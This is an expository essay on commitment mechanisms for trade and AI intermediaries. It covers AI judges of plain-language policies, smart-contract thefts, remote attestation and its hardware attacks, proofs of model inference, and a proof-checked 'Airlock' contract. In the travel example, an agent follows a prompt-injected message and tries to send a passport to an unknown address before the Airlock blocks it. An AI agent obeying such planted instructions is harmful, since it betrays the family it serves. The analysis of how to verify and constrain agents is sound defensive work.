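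Plain-language policies avoid the problem that defeated the copy-only program in the last section, because a judge can see that two policies agree even when their wording differs. People can also write them without a programmer. However, the judge has to interpret them. When one Mirror meets another, each will share if the other will, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their policies. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity for FairBot, but nothing in the Mirror document does. The judge chose sharing on the grounds that a policy of this kind is cooperative in spirit. The author probably meant that, but neither document contains the rule that decided the case, so a trader could not have found it by reading them.

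Glass checked how far the outcome depended on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, and all the disagreements were over borderline cases. In eight cases, Fable's safety filters treated a harmless policy as a cybersecurity risk and blocked the request, so another model had to decide. An escrow agent blocked in this way would leave the buyer's money stuck.

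Misreadings mainly hurt the person whose document the judge misunderstands. If the judge wrongly concludes that a recipient is selfish, the dictator gains 0.68 and the recipient loses 3.43, about five times as much. One mistake can also change a tournament's result. The Mirror policy beat the runner-up by only 0.05 points, so the runner-up would have won if the judge had let it receive one more share.

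In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared contracts written in code with contracts in plain language, and the plain-language ones did badly. Pairs of identical models had to cross a small board, using a chip of the matching colour to enter each square, and on some boards neither could finish without the other's chips. The models could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average. Under a code contract, the game transferred the chips automatically, while under a plain-language contract, a judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether it covered the move.

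On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with contracts in code, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in plain language. Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so its misreadings were not the main problem. Both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 of the four squares players needed help with, so players still had to trade for the rest. Those with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these extra trades as those with code contracts, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract. They seem to have thought it covered more than it did.

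*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found similar gaps. Its agents could write contracts with different terms for different circumstances but often didn't, and they broke agreements when it suited them. Forbidding breaches in the prompt made them less common but often substantially reduced the agents' earnings.

### When enforcement can fail

In *CoopEval*, the software that ran the game also carried out the mediator's plan and collected the contract payments, so nobody could bribe the mediator, edit its plan or refuse to pay. Suppose a defector's payment of 2 arrived only with probability *c*. Cooperating would be the better choice only if 2*c* were above 1, so the contract would work only if more than half of the payments arrived. At the 52% success rate of the first section's lawsuit, the payment is worth 1.04 on average, which is barely enough. A larger payment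 would leave more room for failure, but only if the defector had the money.

The mediators were equally safe, because they always carried out the plan that the players had read. An easy test would be to tell the models that the mediator departs from its plan one time in ten and see whether they still use it. Even Ng and Shen's attackers could lie only to the other traders, because the mediator was part of the simulation. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) comes closer to the problem by studying corruption in groups of five models with a fixed leader.

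The models played for points, which matter to them only because of their instructions, whereas a seller may need this month's money more than next year's customers. Models may also react differently from people. In *CoopEval*, they cooperated less under reputation systems than in repeated play with one partner. By contrast, people seemed to give more when kindness passed through third parties in a 2001 experiment that the paper cites. The comparison is loose because that experiment used a different game and a different form of indirect reciprocity.

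## What did smart contracts show about replacing trust with code?

The experiments in the last section kept thieves out because the software that ran the game also enforced the deals. Smart contracts were the first large attempt to get the same protection with real money. A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Each computer runs the program and checks the result against the others, so no single operator can skip a rule or change a balance.

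Such a program could take the escrow agent's place in the trade from the first section. The buyer sends the 100 in digital money to the program's address. The program pays the seller when it receives a message that the goods have arrived, and otherwise refunds the buyer after thirty days. In principle it meets all four conditions for a credible commitment, because anyone can read the code on the blockchain, the computers run exactly that code, and nobody can change it.

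Smart contracts work very well when both halves of a trade are digital. If someone is buying one digital currency with another, the program waits until it holds both sums, then swaps them in one step that either completes or doesn't happen at all. The seller can't keep the money without handing over the goods, so the buyer doesn't need the seller to be honest, and the buyer's 71% threshold falls to zero. Strangers can also lend to each other, because the borrower locks up tokens worth more than the loan and the program sells them if their price drops too far. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites such systems as evidence that coded commitments can coordinate programs whose owners have millions or billions of dollars at stake.

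They also describe how the simplest digital trades can leak information that others exploit, even when the code runs correctly. Whoever decides the order in which transactions enter the ledger sees them first. If you offer up to 105 for tokens that now cost 100, that person can buy ahead of you, push the price up and sell to you near your limit. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who can read the bids can add a false one just below the top to raise the price.

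### Faulty code

The DAO, an investment fund with no managers, opened on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2016. Investors bought tokens and voted on which projects to back, and a program held the money. Within a month the fund had raised more than $150 million and held nearly 14% of all ether, Ethereum's currency.

On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), a notice from Ethereum's co-founder, explained the method. An investor who wanted to leave could call a "split" function to withdraw their share, and the attacker called it again from inside the first call. Suppose the attacker's share was 10 ether. Before it had finished updating its records, the fund sent the 10 ether to a program that immediately requested it again. The records still showed a share of 10, so the fund paid again, and then again. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, about a third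 of the fund, worth around $50 million. Programmers had already pointed out this kind of flaw, and by 14 June they had proposed fixes, which were waiting for the members' approval.

The fund's rules held the stolen ether for 28 days, which gave people time to argue. Some said the attacker's actions were valid, since the code was the agreement and allowed them. Others wanted to rewrite the ledger. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that the foundation would turn to the community. In the vote among ether holders, 87% supported the rewrite, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. On 20 July a new version of the software moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Roughly 85% of the miners, whose computers then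 maintained the ledger, adopted the new version, according to Buterin (2016) in *Hard Fork Completed*. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger, in which the theft was not reversed, as Ethereum Classic.

So the promise that nobody could alter the outcome held only while most of the people running the computers wanted it to. Altering it helped the victims, but so much of the currency was in the fund that almost every holder had a reason to care. A buyer who loses 100 to a faulty escrow program cannot expect thousands of strangers to change the record. Developers can now attach mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires, a technique the next section covers.

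### False reports from outside

A program on a blockchain cannot directly detect whether a parcel has arrived. A smart contract therefore depends on an oracle, which is any source that reports outside facts to it. In the trade above, the oracle's report is the message that the goods have arrived, and anyone who can forge it can take the 100.

On 18 April 2026, thieves used a false message to take tokens worth about $292 million from an escrow contract. The tokens were rsETH, which KelpDAO issued and people could move between blockchains. When someone locked rsETH on one chain, a verifier confirmed it, and the escrow contract on another chain released the same number of tokens. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier. OpenZeppelin, a company that sells security reviews, describes the attack based on the account of LayerZero, whose messaging system KelpDAO used. The attackers took over two of the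 computers that supplied the verifier's information and flooded the others with traffic until they went offline. They then sent a message that somebody had locked 116,500 tokens, although nobody had locked any. The verifier confirmed it, and the contract released the tokens. The thieves used most of them as security to borrow $190 million from a lending program called Aave. OpenZeppelin found no fault in any of the contracts and concluded that a code audit would not have caught the problem.

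A second verifier would have stopped this attack, but only if it had its own sources of information. If a thief has a 5% chance of corrupting each verifier, the chance of corrupting both is 0.25% if they are independent, but still 5% if they read from the same computers. Similarly, for the buyer and seller, a courier's record and a photograph taken by the same courier count as only one independent source.

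Attackers can exploit price reports in the same way. In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White describes an attacker who forged a price update so that a lending system valued a small deposit at billions of dollars and let the attacker borrow against it.

### Administrator keys

Nobody can repair code that nobody can change, so many developers keep a way to change it. They give customers the address of a small front contract, called a proxy, which passes every request to a second contract that contains the rules. Whoever holds the administrator key can point the proxy at a different second contract, which changes the rules while the address and the money stay where they are.

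Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million this way on 1 April 2026. Any two of its five administrators could act together, and their decisions took effect at once. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the weeks before. The attacker tricked two administrators into signing transactions whose real effect they did not understand, and used a Solana feature that keeps a signature valid indefinitely. On 27 March Drift changed its administrators, which cancelled those signatures, but by 30 March the attacker had collected new ones. On 1 April the attacker used them to take over as administrator, listed a nearly worthless token that the attacker had invented, switched to an oracle that gave it a huge price, removed the limits on withdrawals, and borrowed real assets against it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. The Hacker News (2026) reports Drift's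 statement that the attack exploited no flaw in its contracts.

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) examined 44 million Ethereum contracts and classed about 1.3 million of them (3%) as upgradeable proxies, which have such a key. Their controllers seldom use it. *Proxion* (2024) found that 99.7% of proxies had never switched to new rules, although 51,925 had, and *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that 1.8% of a smaller sample of 32,186 had switched. The key can also pass to a new owner. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) counted 334 contracts that more than one owner had upgraded, so a customer who had checked the owner at the start would later have been relying on someone else.

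These figures are less reassuring than they look because they count contracts, not the money in them, and a few popular designs with more than a million copies dominate the totals. Past upgrades are also weak evidence about the next one, because a controller who plans to rewrite the contract once, when it holds the most money, has the same clean record until then as an honest controller.

A compulsory delay before rule changes take effect gives customers some protection. If the delay is 40 days and a trade takes at most 30, no change can affect a trade already under way, and two tricked signers cannot empty the fund in 12 minutes. But a legitimate fix must also wait 40 days, and The DAO's attacker struck while a fix was still waiting for approval.

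The administrators of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, chose to be able to act quickly, and they did so three days after the KelpDAO theft. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council, in which nine of twelve members must sign, replaced a core contract with a version that could send transactions in another user's name. The council used this version to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account, then restored the original code. Users thanked the council on the forum, and some also asked what would stop it from doing this to anyone else. One, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nine people could change the basic rules of a network securing billions of dollars.

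The token holders then voted, with 91% in favor, to release the ether, worth about $70 million, to help the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But investigators blame North Korean hackers for the theft, and people who held old American judgments against North Korea claimed the ether as North Korean property. In May a US court let the vote go ahead without deciding who was entitled to the money, The Defiant reports.

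### Votes that someone can buy

Some projects try to avoid powerful administrators by letting token holders vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Because tokens are for sale, a buyer can gain control of the project. In February 2022 one member of Build Finance DAO, a fund for new ventures, bought enough tokens to pass a motion letting them issue new ones. The motion failed the first time and passed the second, and the voting software counted every vote correctly. The member then sold off the fund's holdings, created more than a billion new tokens, and came away with about 160 ether, then worth a little under half a million dollars.

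The sum was small, but an escrow service could give attackers more reason to try. Suppose its governing tokens are worth $1 million in total and it holds $5 million of its customers' money. Buying half the tokens would cost about $500,000, or somewhat more as buying pushed up the price, and would give the attacker control of the $5 million. Because few holders vote, an attack could cost even less. If holders vote only a tenth of the tokens, an attacker with slightly more than a tenth can outvote them. A private company that looks after deposits can also be worth less than the deposits, but a thief who buys the company can be identified, and regulators may refuse the sale.

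### How much thieves took

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Three thefts accounted for more than two-thirds of the total, according to Fortune (2025). The largest was about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. The fullest figures for 2026 come from the data site DefiLlama, and Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reports them. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* covers the first half of the year.

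| Period | Counted by | Thefts | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | TRM Labs | 83 | $2.3 billion |
| January to June 2026 | TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million |
| January to November 2025 | DefiLlama | 134 | $2.69 billion |
| January to November 2026 | DefiLlama | 377 | $8.84 billion |

The two counts differ in scope, and totals vary by source even for a single month. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that DefiLlama counted $107 million for November 2026, while the security firm CertiK counted $268 million.

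Both counts attribute most of the losses to something other than flaws in contract code. In the first half of 2026, such flaws accounted for 125 of TRM Labs' 207 thefts, but about 76% of the losses came from the 15% of cases in which thieves gained access to keys, staff or infrastructure. DefiLlama's figures for the eleven months put code flaws at about half the thefts and 5% of the money. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that thieves took that sum in October from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, apparently after breaking into an engineer's laptop. Binance holds its customers' money, so the loss is better evidence about trusting a firm than about trusting code. Without that theft, code flaws account for about a sixth of the remaining $2.5 billion.

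These counts only partly support the conclusion that code is now the safe part. None of them shows how much money passed through contracts safely, and thieves who find it easier to deceive people have less reason to look for flaws in the code. AI systems now find exploitable flaws in contracts far faster than people used to, which helps both thieves and the companies trying to repair the code first.

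### What code cannot settle

Suppose the code has no flaws, nobody holds a key, and the oracle is honest. The courier truthfully reports that a machine of the right model has arrived, and the program pays, but the machine may be shoddy. If a shoddy machine costs the seller 30 and is worth 50 to the buyer, the seller gains 70 by sending it and 40 by sending a good one. A buyer who thinks the seller is honest with probability *p* now expects to gain 40*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 56%. The code has lowered this threshold from 71%, and many more trades would go ahead, but the buyer still needs to trust the seller on anything the program does not measure.

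A smart contract can't enforce a term like "of reasonable quality", because a program needs a condition that comes out true or false from data it already has. A judge can apply the term even to a machine nobody had thought about when the parties signed. The parties could instead list tests for noise, speed and vibration, but the seller would then have a strong incentive to build a machine that passed the tests and fell apart a month later.

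Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what should happen in every possible case, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. In 1988 Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled parties who cannot describe the relevant circumstances in advance well enough for a court to act on them, and who therefore renegotiate once they know more. If the price of steel jumps and the seller's cost of building a machine rises from 60 to 120, the seller would lose 20 at the agreed price of 100 and would rather not build it. The buyer still values the machine at 140, so any price between 120 and 140 suits them both, and two people who could talk would probably settle on one. The program contains only a price of 100 and a refund date, so it cannot adjust the price.

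Legal scholars made related objections soon after The DAO. Karen Levy argued in 2017 that people use contracts in ways that code leaves no room for, such as keeping terms vague on purpose or, often, letting a breach pass because they value the relationship more than the money. Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell, in *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017), argued that the main purpose of contract law is to remedy wrongs after they happen, while a smart contract only ensures that the coded steps happen. A seller who signed under threat, or a buyer who misunderstood the terms, can ask a court to undo the deal, but a smart contract would carry it out anyway.

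Those objections have less force where judges take bribes, because the flexible remedy is then often unavailable in practice. A buyer there may have to choose between a rigid contract and no trade. For standard goods, where quality varies little, the rigid contract is probably the better choice.

Rigidity also has an advantage, as Richard Holden and Anup Malani explain in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* Suppose the seller builds the machine to the buyer's design, so that nobody else wants it. Once the seller has spent the 60, the buyer can cut the price to 50, and the seller is better off accepting than keeping the machine as scrap. A seller who expects this won't start work. Holden and Malani argue that a blockchain can help because it lets the parties bind themselves not to change the terms later. If the program holds 100 and will pay it when an independent inspector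 confirms delivery, the buyer can't force the price down by threatening to withhold payment.

The inspector matters in that example because, if payment needed the buyer's own confirmation, the buyer could withhold it until the seller agreed to send 50 back. The ledger would still show an honest sale at 100. The protection also depends on refusing every change, including the sensible one after the price of steel rose, because the program can't distinguish a buyer who is exploiting the seller from a pair who have agreed on a new price.

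### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent can tell them apart, at least sometimes. Given the order, the messages, the photographs and the steel supplier's invoice, it can judge whether the machine is of reasonable quality, check whether costs really rose, and suggest 130. Code could never apply such terms. Until recently the parties needed a person to apply them, or a panel of token-holding jurors, a method used by some blockchain projects and discussed in a later section.

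The agent also brings back the discretion that code was supposed to remove. Two careful readers can disagree about what "reasonable" means, so the parties can no longer work out the result from the rules before they sign. Wyse and colleagues found with their plain-language contracts that this uncertainty is a drawback even when the judge is accurate. Discretion can also hide dishonesty, because a bribed judge's ruling on quality can look like a debatable one, whereas everyone can see when a program pays the wrong party. Sun and colleagues make this point about mediators who vouch for other agents' programs. These mediators can take a bribe to misreport at little risk because no single participant can prove the cheating.

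An agent that examines photographs and reports "the goods are acceptable" is also an oracle. If a smart contract pays out based on that report, it relies on a single verifier, as KelpDAO's escrow did, and a seller who can doctor the photographs can get paid without tampering with the code.

The designer can at least limit the harm a wrong answer can do. KelpDAO's contract released the tokens to whatever address the forged message named. A contract for the machine could instead hold the 100 itself and let the agent only pay the buyer, pay the seller, or divide the sum between them. Someone who took over the agent could then send the money to the wrong party, but not to an outside account. The seller would still have a reason to offer a bribe of up to 60. The parties could narrow the agent's role further by having the code pay the seller automatically when the buyer confirms that all is well,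 and calling on the agent only when the buyer objects.

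## How can a stranger check which policy an AI intermediary is running?

Even if an agent can only pay the buyer, pay the seller or divide the money, both sides need to know how it chooses. Suppose an escrow firm publishes fair rules on its website. The buyer can see the rules and later the decision, but not the process in between, which runs on the firm's computers.

The policy has several parts. Chan and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is the model as set up for one user with its own tools, memory and history. They point out that two instances of the same model can behave differently. To know what an escrow agent will do, the parties would have to pin down all of these:

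- The model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced. The firm could substitute a cheaper model, or one that it had retrained to favour certain sellers.
- The instructions. One extra line telling the model to side with the seller in doubtful cases would settle most close disputes.
- The surrounding code, which passes documents to the model and turns its answer into a payment. This code could leave out the buyer's photographs, or run the model five times and keep the answer that the firm prefers.
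- The tools, such as the courier's tracking service, and the agent's memory of earlier cases.
- The inputs. An honest agent will still pay the wrong party if someone feeds it a forged delivery record.
- The right to update any of the above.

### Fingerprints

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For the standard functions, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If the firm publishes fingerprints of its weights, instructions and code, anyone who later has the files can check that they haven't changed.

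A buyer who has the model's files can compute their fingerprint and compare it with the one the firm committed to, without having to trust anyone. This takes very little computation, even for a model that fills many gigabytes. If the firm keeps its weights secret, the fingerprint is useful only when the firm shows the file to an auditor or a court, who can then confirm that it matches.

The firm can also publish the fingerprint of one model and run another, so the buyer needs further evidence that the decision came from the published files.

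### Remote attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Through remote attestation, such a processor can produce a signed report identifying the software it is running. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes the usual procedure. The processor derives a signing key from a secret it contains, then uses the key to sign a report on the state of the machine and the protected software, including the software's fingerprint. The chipmaker issues certificates for the keys of its genuine processors. The buyer's computer checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the reported fingerprint with that of the published code.

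An AI intermediary's published code would contain the fingerprints of the permitted weights and instructions and block any others from loading. An attestation report describes the machine only at one moment, so the code would also have to block updates while a trade was open. Attestation does not protect against forged inputs.

The method works for large models with little slowdown. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite tests in which Nvidia's confidential-computing mode slowed its graphics chips by no more than 7%. Based on Sakurai's figures, checking a report takes about 14 milliseconds, excluding the time to produce and send it. The buyer has to trust the chipmaker, whoever read the published code and, as has been clear since 2025, whoever has physical access to the machine.

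### Attacks on secure hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used second-hand parts to build a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They used the device to extract a fully updated Intel server's keys for signing attestation reports. They could then sign reports for software running with no protection, and they passed Nvidia's attestation check in the same way. Two similar attacks earlier in 2025 had worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

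A cost of $1,000 is not much of a barrier for an escrow service. If the 100 in the trade is in dollars, a firm with a hundred open trades holds $10,000, ten times the cost of the attack. The firm may also own the computer, which would make it the party best placed to carry out the attack. Chuang and colleagues point out that chipmakers designed these protections for data centres whose operators guard the machines, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. One example was BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could trade ahead of BuilderNet's users without detection, as in the ordering problem in the last section.

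Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does offer updates for another flaw that requires physical access, although the company considers that flaw out of scope too. When a researcher announced in March 2026 that he had extracted a key from an older Intel platform, Intel (2026) answered that he had possession of the machines he tested and that they lacked the latest fixes.

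Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, because that would mean redesigning the processor's memory encryption. He proposes checking where the machine is instead. An organisation that people trust to guard its computers, such as a cloud company, signs a certificate for the identity number of each of its processors. The buyer's software then checks that the processor in the attestation report is on the organisation's list. This check adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel also advises people who rely on a platform to find out how well its owner protects it. These checks make attestation more reliable, but only if the buyer trusts the organisation guarding the machine.

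Researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD's server chips that could have let a dishonest cloud company read protected memory and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. They told AMD in August 2025, and the flaw became public in April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fix for one of its newest server lines to late November 2025. A buyer can now reject any machine without the fix, because the attestation report includes the firmware version. Before the announcement, a buyer who made every check correctly could still have accepted a forged report.

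### Proofs that an output came from a given model

Cryptography can let a buyer check, without special hardware, that a decision came from a particular model. The firm first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint. With each decision, it sends a proof that those weights produced the output from the documents in the case. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and forging one should be infeasible even for the computer's owner. Someone still has to confirm that the commitment matches the agreed model, and *NanoZK* (2026) makes this an explicit step of the check.

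Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system needed 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. A language model runs once for every token (a word or part of one) it writes. With a 13-billion-weight model, zkLLM needed 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and 803 seconds to produce the proof for each run. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

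The preparation figure may be too high. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of how a model was trained, computes the commitment to the weights once and reuses it afterwards. Even if the same applies here, proving would still take 18 days, in a trade where the buyer gets a refund after 30 days. A one-token verdict would take only about 13 minutes to prove, but it would give the parties no reasons.

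There are two ways to reduce the wait. *NanoZK* produces a separate proof for each layer of the model, or step in its computation, so many computers can work at once and the wait is roughly as long as the slowest layer takes. In the lightweight protocol from March 2026, the firm commits to all the intermediate numbers, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network instead of proving the whole computation. The buyer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. Since the buyer sees only a sample, a firm that substitutes another model risks being caught but may get away with it.

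The timings above come from models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and the strongest current models are much larger. The proofs also cover only the model's arithmetic. If the parties have not fixed the instructions and the source of randomness, the firm can run the model several times and send a valid proof for the answer it prefers.

### Running the model again

The simplest check is to rerun the same model on the same documents on somebody else's computer. This works for models of any size as long as the other computer has the weights, so it suits openly published models best. If a developer keeps its weights secret, only the developer or an auditor it admits can repeat the run. Whoever repeats the run also sees the parties' documents.

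*DiFR* addresses the problem that two honest runs of the same model can give different results, because language models choose their words partly at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. Using the same random seed for both runs removes most of the difference, but the checker still has to allow for a little. Comparing only the final rulings is a weak test. In Glass's game with policies in plain English, a different model gave the same ruling in 79 of 81 cases, so a swap would usually go unnoticed. Comparing the full text, or the numbers the model computes while producing it, reveals much more.

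Each repeat takes about as much computation as the original run, so a checker might repeat only a random sample. Suppose it repeats 5% of decisions and always recognises a substitution. A firm that uses the wrong model 50 times has a 92% chance of getting caught at least once, but a firm that does so once has only a 5% chance. In the trade, the seller would pay a bribe of up to 60 for a false ruling. Deterring a single bribed decision would therefore require a deposit of at least 60/0.05, or 1,200, which the firm would forfeit if caught. If the checker repeated every decision before any money moved, the parties wouldn't need a deposit, but they would have to trust the checker not to collude with the firm.

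### Checking each action instead of the agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that checks what an agent is about to do, regardless of which model it uses. The agent works inside a sealed program, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract provides. The parties write the contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must always hold, a goal that releases payment, and rules for ending the contract if nobody reaches the goal. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the clauses will still hold. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

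The Airlock generates the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The statement must show that the clauses hold both during and after the action, in every situation consistent with what the agent can see and for every result the tool's description allows. The description must also allow at least one result. Otherwise, the agent could "prove" anything about an action the description left out, since a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true.

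The paper's main example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The clauses require that:

- the agent commits at most €2,000, including fees;
- the passport goes only to the consulate;
- every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Some terms, such as whether a hotel is good enough, need judgement. When they sign, the parties agree on an "expert" to judge these terms. In this case the expert is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photographs and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and €300 in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency gets the €300 once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or thirty days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

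In the sample session, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating from the expert and gets a 5. A second request returns the same 5 because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. The agent then requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora, gets an 8, and books a night there for €900. The proof is easy because 900 is below 2,000 and 8 is above 7.

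Later the agent reads a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to send it. The Airlock refuses without recognising the prompt injection, because the address is not the consulate's and the agent therefore cannot prove that the clause would hold. An attempt to collect the €300 before the visa arrives fails in the same way. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the goal has been met and the Airlock pays the agency. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't refuse to pay for finished work.

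An ordinary rule might cap each night at €666, which would rule out a sensible plan costing €900, €600 and €500. The travel contract allows any plan that stays within the total, but its clauses don't guarantee a good one. If the agent spends €900 on each of the first two nights, it has €200 left for the third and may find nothing. The family would get its €300 back but still have €1,800 of bookings for an incomplete trip.

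Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold whatever the agent does, and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The result depends on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's honesty.

| The guarantee assumes that | In the travel contract, it could fail if |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug let through a false proof that a booking fits the budget |
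| The tools' descriptions cover everything that can happen | A hotel could cancel, but the description treated bookings as permanent |
| The Airlock starts the contract within its limits and keeps it there between actions | The Airlock left too little time to close the contract by day 30 |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Its host changed a booking after the check |
| The records match the world | The booking site charged a fee that the records left out |
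| The clauses give the parties the protection they want | The clauses left out something the family cared about |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent had its own internet connection and a copy of the passport |

The paper suggests that the parties write down how they will handle each assumption before they sign. They can prove some assumptions and make a named party responsible for others. They can also test an assumption to reduce the risk that it is false, or knowingly accept that risk. For example, the payment company might be responsible for respecting its charge limits, and the Airlock's provider for keeping the agent sealed in.

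The parties use remote attestation to check that the Airlock is genuine. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host one, since the parties "check what runs, not who runs it". Given the attacks on secure hardware, this is too optimistic when the host has physical access to the machine. Elsewhere in the paper, the host is a third party that both sides trust, which is safer.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the Airlock enforces even badly written contracts as written. Their example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The travel contract has a similar gap. Its formulas require a hotel on each of the three nights but don't specify a city, so an agency could book well-rated hotels in three countries and collect its fee. Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI agents to draft the clauses, explain them in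 ordinary language, and look for absurd outcomes that the clauses would allow. A family that saw the three-country trip before signing would add a clause to rule it out.

They have not yet measured how well any of this works in practice. An agent may fail to find a proof, or find it too late, because each proof allows for only limited change while the agent prepares it. Nobody knows yet what the contracts would cost to write. The contract treats the expert model's rating as the truth, so a hotel that manipulates the model into giving it a 7 has satisfied the contract.

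### An agent that provably forgets

Sometimes the parties need to know what an agent will remember. Suppose the seller is offering a chemical recipe instead of a machine. The buyer won't pay before seeing it, but has no reason to pay afterward. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Ordinary escrow doesn't help, because a buyer who inspects the recipe and asks for a refund still knows it.

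Schlegel and Sun study what would change if people could commit to forgetting. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that it did. The software equivalent is an agent in a trusted execution environment, where attestation shows that the code deletes what it has read. Suppose a seller gives this agent a recipe, and a buyer gives it money and a list of tests. If the recipe passes, the agent sends the recipe to the buyer and the money to the seller. If it fails, the agent returns the money and deletes the recipe, so the buyer learns only that it failed. Similarly, an auctioneer who provably forgot the losing bids couldn't use them against the bidders later.

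Forgetting can also take the place of a promise. In one example, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days, and the customer's value for the product is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A pharmacist who remembers will charge 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers expect this, so only those who value the product at 0.6 or more buy on the first day. On average the pharmacist earns 0.4 × 0.9 from them and 0.3 × 0.3 from those who wait and buy on the second day, a total of 0.45. A pharmacist who forgets charges 0.5 each day, and half of all customers buy both times, for an average of 0.5. The pharmacist could earn the same by promising not to raise the price, but the customer would have to believe the promise.

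The agent must also reveal very little while it holds the secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one recipe from a million, so the code has to limit how many questions the buyer can ask. Explaining the verdict in words may also give away part of the secret. Schlegel and Sun suggest having several copies of the model check one another's reasoning for leaks. Physical attacks are a worse problem here than in escrow, because the theft of a recipe may go unnoticed, while a wrong payment is visible.

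### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Even if the buyer and seller can verify exactly which weights, instructions and code will decide their case, they can't tell by reading billions of weights what the model will do when a machine arrives with a scratched casing.

Testing a model on invented disputes is worthwhile if attestation shows that the same model is deciding the real case. Without attestation, the firm could give testers a fair model and use another for its customers.

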